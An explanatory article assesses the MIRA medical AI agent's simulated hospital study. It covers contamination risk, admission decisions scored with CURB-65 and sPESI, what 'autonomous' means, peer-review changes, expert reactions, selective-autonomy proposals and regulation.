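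MIRA would not easily recall a memorised letter, because it starts with a one-line complaint and the patient agent retells the history in everyday language, losing most of the original wording. MIRA does receive the examination findings and scan reports word for word, and a distinctive sentence in them could trigger recall of the rest of the letter. But by then the scan report often describes the disease anyway, so memory would help most with patients whose results are inconclusive.

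A model trained on many of these records could also learn the hospital's habits, such as which tests its doctors order for stomach pain, without memorizing any one patient. This subtler form of contamination would improve MIRA's match with the charted tests more than it would improve its diagnoses.

Unlike most of the sandbox's other flaws, contamination would help only MIRA, because the doctors in Germany had not memorised the Boston records. The tidy patient and the missing results affected both MIRA and the doctors. Contamination could therefore inflate MIRA's lead as well as its accuracy. If MIRA had relied on memory for about a third of the 48 cases that only it got right, its lead over the board-certified group would no longer be statistically significant. Nothing in the published results suggests that this happened, and the access rules make it unlikely.

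Newer models may also have seen these records, so good results from them on the same cases can't settle the matter. Testing on cases from a hospital that has never released its data would settle it. The team says it is working on follow-up studies of how well MIRA generalises, but it hasn't announced a test of this kind.

### In the main study, MIRA did not decide whether to admit

The abstract of *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents* credits MIRA with "appropriate admission decisions". The 574 main cases provide no evidence for this, because the Boston hospital had admitted all of these patients and MIRA could end a case only with the Admission tool. It could not, for example, have sent a patient with mild diverticulitis home with tablets. The doctors also ended their cases with the Admission tool.

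The team built new cases of patients who could go home, so that MIRA had a real choice about whether to admit. These cases couldn't come from MIMIC-IV, because the database lacks the history and examination findings of people who went straight home from the emergency department.

The team took ten patients with pneumonia and ten with pulmonary embolism from MIMIC-IV as templates and made four variants of each, which gave 80 cases. Supervised by a board-certified physician, it wrote or adjusted the history, examination, vital signs, test results, scans and medicines. Each variant had a correct answer, either admission or discharge.

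For these cases, MIRA ended the visit with the CloseCase tool. According to the tool's description, MIRA should choose discharge if the patient can safely go home, possibly with a follow-up visit within one or two days, and admission if the patient needs inpatient care, including a short stay for observation. MIRA still had to interview the patient, order tests and work out the diagnosis before choosing.

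### The two risk scores

The team chose pneumonia and pulmonary embolism because doctors have simple scores for estimating how dangerous they are. The pneumonia score, CURB-65, is named after the initials of its first four items (confusion, urea, respiratory rate and blood pressure) and its age limit. The pulmonary embolism score is sPESI, the simplified Pulmonary Embolism Severity Index. Both scores give one point for each item that applies.

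| CURB-65 | sPESI |
|---|---|
| New confusion | Age over 80 |
| Urea above 7 mmol/L (urea nitrogen above about 20 mg/dL) | Cancer, now or in the past |
| 30 or more breaths a minute | Chronic heart failure or lung disease |
| Systolic blood pressure below 90 or diastolic of 60 or less | Pulse of 110 or more |
| Age 65 or over | Systolic blood pressure below 100 |
| | Oxygen saturation below 90% |

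A pneumonia patient with 0 or 1 point can usually be treated at home. A score of 2 is borderline and often leads to a short hospital stay, and patients with 3 or more points normally need to be admitted. With sPESI, only a score of 0 counts as low risk.

The pneumonia patient from the earlier examples had a urea nitrogen of 22.9 mg/dL, which gives one point. If he is under 65, thinks clearly and has normal breathing and blood pressure, his score is 1 and he may be able to go home. At 70, he would have 2 points and probably stay. For a 50-year-old with a clot in the lung and no other illness, a pulse of 95 gives an sPESI of 0, while a pulse of 115 gives 1, which is no longer low risk. Small changes like these can turn one template into several variants with different answers.

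Doctors use the scores alongside their own judgment. CURB-65 doesn't include the oxygen level, so a 30-year-old who can barely get enough oxygen may score 0 and still need hospital care. Neither score accounts for whether the patient lives alone or can keep tablets down.

MIRA didn't receive either score, and the team told a referee that MIRA justified its decisions well without explicit instructions to use them. This is accurate but omits that the description of CloseCase includes an instruction to add clinical scores "whenever possible", with qSOFA, a quick score for patients with a suspected infection, as an example. The idea of using a score therefore came from the instruction, though MIRA had to choose a suitable one itself.

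### No missed admissions, but nine unnecessary ones

| | Pulmonary embolism | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Needed admission and were admitted | 20 of 20 | 18 of 18 |
| Could go home and were sent home | 14 of 20 | 19 of 22 |
| Could go home but were admitted | 6 of 20 | 3 of 22 |
| Correct decisions overall | 34 of 40 (85%) | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |

MIRA admitted every patient who needed a bed and sent home 33 of the 42 who could safely leave. The discharges show that it was telling the two groups apart, since an agent that admitted everybody would also have perfect recall. In its replies to the referees, the team emphasised the perfect recall, and one referee called the performance impressive.

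All nine mistakes were unnecessary admissions. If MIRA were equally likely to err in either direction, all nine errors would go the same way only about once in 250 tries, so it seems to lean towards admitting patients. That is the better way for a system like this to lean, because a patient sent home with a dangerous clot can die, while an unnecessary night in hospital mostly wastes money and a bed. Some of the nine may also have been milder disagreements than they look, because the tool counts observation stays as admissions.

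The effect of this caution depends on how many patients need a bed. In the test, about half did. Suppose instead that a department sees 100 people with pulmonary embolism and only 20 need admission. If MIRA admitted 30% of the other 80, the same rate as in the test, it would fill 24 beds unnecessarily, worsening any existing shortage, and more than half of its admissions would be people who could have gone home.

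The published results cover only MIRA. No doctors worked through these 80 cases, so it isn't clear whether six unnecessary admissions out of 20 is worse than usual. Many doctors are also reluctant to send someone home with a clot in the lung.

### Ten templates per disease

The 40 cases for each disease come from only ten patients, with four variants of each. Variants of the same patient share much of their background, so if MIRA handles one well, it will probably handle a similar one well too. Four variants therefore provide less evidence than four different patients would.

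To allow for this, the team calculated its main confidence intervals by resampling whole templates, each with its four variants. Among patients who could go home, the true share MIRA would correctly discharge could be anywhere from 43% to 94% for pulmonary embolism and from 68% to 100% for pneumonia.

Resampling doesn't work for missed admissions. The results contain none, so every resample also contains none, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if MIRA could never miss one. The team also published exact intervals that avoid this problem but treat all the cases as independent. According to these, MIRA could still miss up to 17% of the necessary admissions for pulmonary embolism and 18% for pneumonia. If the variants of each template were so alike that only the ten original patients counted, the limit would be about 31% for either disease.

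The cases may also be easier than real ones. The team wrote each case to have a definite answer and doesn't report how many were borderline. It is easy to decide whether to admit a patient with a score of 0 and normal vital signs, or one with low blood pressure and confusion. Emergency doctors spend more time on the patients in between, such as a frail woman of 79 with mild pneumonia and nobody at home to look after her.

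The team chose these two diseases because both have an accepted score. Doctors have nothing as simple for many patients with abdominal pain, the most common complaint among the conditions in the main study. MIRA's judgment about which of those patients can go home is untested.

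## What "autonomous" means for MIRA

In the *Nature* study, "autonomous" means that no person takes part in a run until MIRA has admitted the patient. The software gives MIRA one line with the patient's main symptom. Physicians checked MIRA's work only afterwards. Zhang and colleagues, from the same group, similarly define an autonomous system as one that can complete a diagnostic workflow without continuous human input. The group has also used the word for simpler systems, including in the title of Ferber and colleagues' 2025 oncology study.

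### Who decides what during a run

An agent can work alone and still have little to decide. In the table, "MIRA" includes the second model, which writes its plans.

| Decision | Who makes it | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Questions for the patient | MIRA | No more than two at a time |
| Tests and scans | MIRA | Only values on the fixed lists |
| Drugs and doses | MIRA | No list of drug names or doses |
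| Procedures | MIRA | Only names in the catalogue |
| Diagnosis | MIRA | None, as MIRA types it freely |
| When to stop | MIRA | 20 turns of conversation at most |
| Admission or discharge | The designers, except in the 80 extra cases | The main study allowed only admission |
| Order of the main stages | The designers | |
| Available tools and permitted values | The designers | |
| Whether an order reaches a patient | Nobody | The sandbox has no link to a ward, laboratory or pharmacy |

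MIRA makes most of the medical decisions within organisational limits set by its designers. Those limits by themselves don't make MIRA less autonomous than a junior doctor, who also follows a department's routine and orders from its menus. But a junior doctor can phone a colleague, ask for a test that isn't on the menu, or wait to see how the patient is in an hour. MIRA has no tool for asking a person for help or keeping a patient under observation.

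The sandbox treats MIRA as the doctor in charge. MIRA's instructions begin "You are a medical superintelligence" and never mention a supervisor, according to the supplementary information to *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents*. On the FHIR server, the team registered MIRA as a "practitioner", the type of entry that normally represents a doctor or nurse.

### Three meanings of the word

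"Autonomous" can mean that an agent works without a person at each step, that it acts without a person's approval, or that it bears responsibility for the patient's care. The study provides much more evidence for some of these than for others.

MIRA differs from a chatbot because it works without a person at each step. The team tested this directly in more than a thousand runs across the main cases, the admission test and the altered patients, and MIRA closed every case itself. This is very strong evidence that it can get from a complaint to an admission alone, regardless of the quality of its decisions.

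An agent acting without approval would, for example, send an antibiotic order to the pharmacy before any doctor had seen it. The sandbox had no approval step, so the software accepted MIRA's orders without a doctor's review. But these orders could not harm anyone, so the study doesn't show what would happen if a hospital left out that step.

The safety review found 42 incorrect fields in 468 drug orders for 56 patients. At most 42 orders (9%) contained a mistake, if each incorrect field was in a different order, and at least 15 (3%) did, if the mistakes overlapped as much as possible. If the faulty orders were spread evenly across patients, a department working without approval could expect one for roughly a quarter to three quarters of its patients. Many would be harmless or easy for a nurse to notice, but the numbers are still a good reason to keep an approval step.

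Bearing responsibility means answering to the patient, the employer and possibly a court if something goes wrong. Responsibility depends on laws, contracts and professional rules, so an accuracy score can't establish it. It never became an issue in the study because the Boston hospital had treated these patients years earlier. On a ward, if MIRA left the stop date off an order for a blood thinner, as it did with enoxaparin, and the patient bled, the patient might hold the signing doctor, the hospital or the software company responsible. If MIRA could act without approval, no doctor would sign the order, and responsibility would be harder to assign.

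### How the claim changed in peer review

In the *Peer Review File*, the first referee wrote that the manuscript's central claims of "fully autonomous" operation and superiority over physicians were "not yet supported by the evidence presented". Seven detailed criticisms followed, about the code, the scoring, the choice of doctors, the simulation, the data and the statistics, but none used the word "autonomous". The referee seems to have accepted that MIRA worked alone but doubted that the test was realistic enough for such a strong claim.

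The team added evaluations and toned down its language. The referees quoted the first manuscript, so readers can compare some of the wording.

| First manuscript | Published paper |
|---|---|
| "fully autonomous" | "autonomous", in a "sandboxed EHR environment" |
| Navigates "all options available to practicing physicians" | Navigates "a large fraction of the option space" |
| "significantly outperforming six human physicians" | "outperformed physicians in diagnostic accuracy", in simulations |

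The team was right to drop "fully", because the designers had fixed so much in advance. The change in the last row is less of an improvement. A referee had asked the team to write that the system outperformed "a cohort of six physicians in a simulated EHR environment". The published abstract mentions the simulation but not the number of physicians, which had grown to ten. It therefore still sounds like a claim about physicians in general.

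The word "Towards" could have been in the title from the start, since it already appears at the top of the team's first reply to the referees. So it may not be another concession, though it looks like one.

The abstract also mentions "governed access" to patient data and "permitted EHR actions within defined safety constraints", but in context these phrases describe what future co-pilots for physicians will need. MIRA had fixed lists of tools and values, but the study didn't test, for example, which patients' records an agent should be able to open or which orders it may place without a signature.

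The team went further in its replies than in the abstract, telling the surgeon among the referees that it sees such agents in the near term as assistants under physician supervision, "not as stand-alone providers". It also expects humans to keep interviewing and examining patients for the foreseeable future, which would remove the first part of MIRA's procedure from any early product. The team also noted that others are already testing AI services that deal directly with patients, including an "AI hospital town" in China and the start-up FutureClinic.

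The stronger language remains in places. The supplementary information calls medical agents "autonomous actors or teammates" and contrasts them with tools built for specific purposes. By the last round of review, the referees no longer objected, and one praised the study as a benchmark for "autonomous EHR-integrated clinical AI".

### Whether "co-pilot" contradicts "autonomous"

TU Dresden's press release, *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026), presents MIRA as a co-pilot in the headline and calls it an autonomous agent in the text. In it, Ferber says that MIRA carried out steps of the clinical workflow "autonomously within the test environment".

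MIRA can be both "autonomous" and a "co-pilot" if the first word describes how it worked in the test and the second describes the job it might do in a hospital. A system can prepare a whole case alone and then leave the decision to a doctor.

The study provides less evidence for calling MIRA a "co-pilot" than for calling it "autonomous", even though "co-pilot" sounds more modest. The ten physicians handled the same cases separately from MIRA, so the results don't show whether a doctor with MIRA would do better than a doctor alone, save time, or simply approve whatever it suggested. The headline's statement that MIRA "supports clinical workflows" is also premature, since the study took place entirely in a simulation.

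In the press release, Kather compares MIRA to an aircraft's autopilot, which relieves the crew of routine work while people remain responsible. The comparison fits in that respect, but an autopilot has more freedom than the team proposes for MIRA. Pilots choose a course and altitude, then monitor the system without approving each movement of the controls. An autopilot can also disconnect with a warning and hand control back to the crew, which MIRA can't do.

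Other descriptions emphasize either MIRA's supporting role or its autonomy. Nature Asia describes MIRA and Google's AMIE as models that can "assist" with patient management. In a post on the day of publication, Kather called MIRA an autonomous agent that "runs end to end through a clinical patient case". Both descriptions are accurate, but each on its own gives a very different impression of the system.

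### What the team proposes for real use

*Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents* predicts in its discussion that hospitals will start with narrow, frequent tasks under explicit physician review, such as recording home medicines, assembling laboratory panels, drafting requests for a specialist's opinion and suggesting orders that follow guidelines.

The team describes two longer-term roles for an agent. It could recommend treatments for a physician to approve, or it could carry out routine tasks "under varying levels of human supervision". In the second role, it could place some orders, such as a standard blood test, without individual approval. The team doesn't say which orders it would allow, and a hospital would have to decide this before using such an agent.

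With all the team's proposed safeguards in place, an order for ceftriaxone could go through these steps:

1. MIRA fills in the order, and the record stores it as a draft. FHIR already has a status field that separates drafts from active orders.
2. A second agent checks the order against the drug's official product information and the patient's record.
3. A fixed rule blocks the order if the patient already has one for the same drug within a set time.
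4. A physician reads the draft, edits it if necessary and approves it. Only then does the pharmacy receive it.

The fixed rule can also block a correct order. The patient with a potassium level of 7.0 already took insulin for diabetes when MIRA ordered an emergency dose. A rule that treated all insulin as the same drug could have delayed the emergency dose, so the rule would need an exception or a quick way for a doctor to override it.

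The second agent might overlook the same things as MIRA, especially if both run on the same model. The physician would see about eight drug orders per patient, most of them correct. People who check a system that is nearly always right tend to stop looking closely (automation bias). The team could measure this in the sandbox by planting mistakes in MIRA's drafts and counting how many the physicians correct before signing.

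The team also suggests reversing the roles, so that the doctor writes the order and MIRA checks it. MIRA could flag a wrong dose or suggest a missing test, and the doctor would decide whether to change the order. The assistant from OpenAI and Penda Health already works in a similar way. Using MIRA as a checker is probably the safest place to start, because if it missed a problem, the doctor's order would go ahead as it does today. False alarms would still take up doctors' time, and doctors might begin to ignore the warnings.

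### What outside experts said

Seven outside experts commented on MIRA and AMIE in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to presentation of two new medical AI models*. None objected to calling MIRA autonomous within the simulation, and Alfonso Valencia used the word. Their reservations were about what the results mean for real hospitals.

Ignacio Miranda Gómez, who heads a breast imaging unit in Barcelona, thinks MIRA's most disruptive advance is its ability to turn reasoning into orders, more than its slightly better diagnoses. He calls it probably the closest step yet towards a true "clinical co-pilot", but wants professionals to remain responsible for supervision and final decisions. Julie Jacko, a professor of health informatics in Edinburgh, called the study "a compelling demonstration of feasibility". The blood test results support her caution that some scores reward MIRA for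 repeating what the Boston doctors did or for ordering more, which isn't the same as better judgment.

Several experts focused on the lack of real patients. Dominic Oliver, a psychiatry researcher at Oxford, pointed out that real patients may not realise that something they have noticed is a symptom. Midhun Parakkal Unni of the University of Sheffield called large-scale real-world testing "an absolute necessity", partly because people may behave differently when their lives are at risk. Catherine Pope, a medical sociologist at Oxford, stressed that such systems would have to work in partnership with clinicians.

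MIRA led the board-certified group by 19 percentage points in pneumonia and 16 in urinary tract infections, compared with 2 in pulmonary embolism and 4 in cholecystitis. The gaps in the two infections were among the largest, although MIRA and the doctors were least accurate there. Wei Xing, a mathematician at Sheffield, had argued that the gap was smallest for those infections and that easy diagnoses such as appendicitis and pancreatitis accounted for most of MIRA's lead. Xing also argued, correctly, that a simulation with old records and no practising doctors can't show how MIRA would perform in a hospital.

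Valencia wants other researchers to use the systems before anyone relies on the results. He sees MIRA's open-source code as an advantage over AMIE, which outsiders can't examine, though the advantage is only partial because the code depends on two closed OpenAI models. In a post on the cancer news site OncoDaily, the pathologist Jorge Reis-Filho calls the study "commendable progress" and says he expects hospital infrastructure and reliable access to the models to matter as much as the models themselves. A department that used MIRA for its orders would need a plan for OpenAI outages.

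The experts say little about legal liability. Miranda Gómez's division of labour makes liability simple to assign if a doctor approves every order, though the doctor might then be liable for a mistake hidden among eight drafts. It doesn't settle who is liable when an agent handles some patients without review, as the Dresden group proposed three months later.

### An agent that hands over uncertain cases

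In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed "selective autonomy". Their agent, which runs on a hospital's own computers, would handle the cases it is likely to get right and send the rest to a doctor.

The agent works through each case five times. Software then compares the meaning of the five diagnoses and calculates a consistency score, with values near 1 if they all say much the same thing. At 0.90 or above, the agent's diagnosis stands. Below that, a doctor reviews the case. The group simulated this rule on 551 of MIRA's cases:

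| | Agent right | Agent wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent keeps the case | 269 | 3 | 272 |
| Doctor reviews the case | 230 | 49 | 279 |

The rule sent 49 of the 52 wrong diagnoses to a doctor and left the other three with the agent. Because the agent kept only 272 cases, its true error rate on such cases could plausibly be as high as 3%. Doctors would still review half of the patients, and the agent would have been right in 82% of those cases.

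The group also tried using the probability that the model assigned to its own words, which would need only one run, but this was less reliable. In the experiment without the patient's history, consistency fell sharply along with accuracy, but the model's probabilities barely changed, and for pneumonia they rose.

Consistency can't reveal a mistake that the agent makes every time. The group found several such mistakes on VivaBench, a set of 990 cases from published reports in ten specialty groups. In one, the patient had secretly taken a drug that caused the symptoms, but the agent diagnosed a rare thyroid-related muscle disorder. At the best threshold on this set, the agent kept 32% of the cases and was right in 89.9% of them. One error in ten cases is too many for diagnoses that nobody reviews, although the physicians who examined some of these errors thought the agent's answer was reasonable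 for a first visit.

The method is also hard to use in practice because each of the five runs in the simulation includes a new interview, and a person with severe abdominal pain won't answer the same questions five times. A hospital could interview the patient once and repeat only the later steps, but the score would then not reflect differences caused by the questions, and the hospital would have to test the threshold again. Five runs also require about five times as much computing as one. Accuracy was lower in older patients, so a hospital would need to check that the cases the agent kept were as safe for them as for younger patients.

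This agent is no more able than MIRA to work without a person at each step. It goes further toward acting without approval because it includes a rule for when a doctor's review might be unnecessary. But the rule covers only the diagnosis and does not specify which drugs or operations the agent could order without a signature. Nobody has used the rule on a patient in the study. The hospital remains responsible and would set the threshold and decide when a doctor must step in.

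### Towards real patients and regulation

The prospective study that the MIRA team wants could begin cautiously with a silent trial, in which the agent works on the records of patients as they arrive but staff never see its orders. Researchers could then compare MIRA's orders with what the doctors did, without any risk to the patients. This would test MIRA on current cases, but not what happens after a doctor follows its advice.

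Related systems are at different stages of testing. According to Xing, an earlier study tested AMIE with real patients, and the doctors' care plans were more practical and cost-effective than AMIE's. This matters for MIRA because its scores don't measure whether a plan would work for a particular patient. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a 2026 review, describes a design from the Mayo Clinic with nine agents for scans of injured patients. One agent checks that staff ordered the right scan, another looks for bleeding and fractures, and others draft the report and alert the clinicians. The design was a proof of concept without prospective validation.

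| System | Works without a person at each step | Acts without approval | Used with real patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRA | Yes | Only in the sandbox | Not in the study |
| MIRA with pending orders | Yes, until the signature | No | Proposal only |
| Zhang and colleagues' agent | Yes | Simulated for half of the diagnoses | Not in the study |
| Mayo Clinic design | Partly, with less human input at each stage | Can alert clinicians, but its reports are preliminary | Proof of concept |
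| AMIE | Yes, in conversation | No, as it places no orders | Yes, in an earlier study |
| Penda Health assistant | No, it comments on a clinician's work | No | Yes |

None of these systems bears responsibility for a patient's care.

Whether a doctor approves each order also matters for regulation. In the European Union, software intended to diagnose or treat individual patients generally counts as a medical device, and the manufacturer needs clinical evidence before selling it. In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some software that advises health professionals. One condition is that they can review the basis for each recommendation and don't have to rely mainly on the software. A version of MIRA that suggested a blood test and explained why might qualify, but one that sent its own prescriptions to the pharmacy would not, because the exemption covers only software that advises.

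The rules for medical software depend on the country and on what the software does, so Valencia goes too far in saying that the law requires prospective studies with real patients and ethical oversight for any application in medicine. But regulators seem very unlikely to accept less than this for an agent that prescribes drugs or requests operations on its own.

Regulators also need to know which version of a product they are assessing. If OpenAI changed or withdrew either of MIRA's models, the replacement could prescribe differently even with the same tools and instructions, and the hospital would need new evidence that the agent was safe. A model on the hospital's own computers, like the one Zhang and colleagues used, stays the same until the hospital replaces it.
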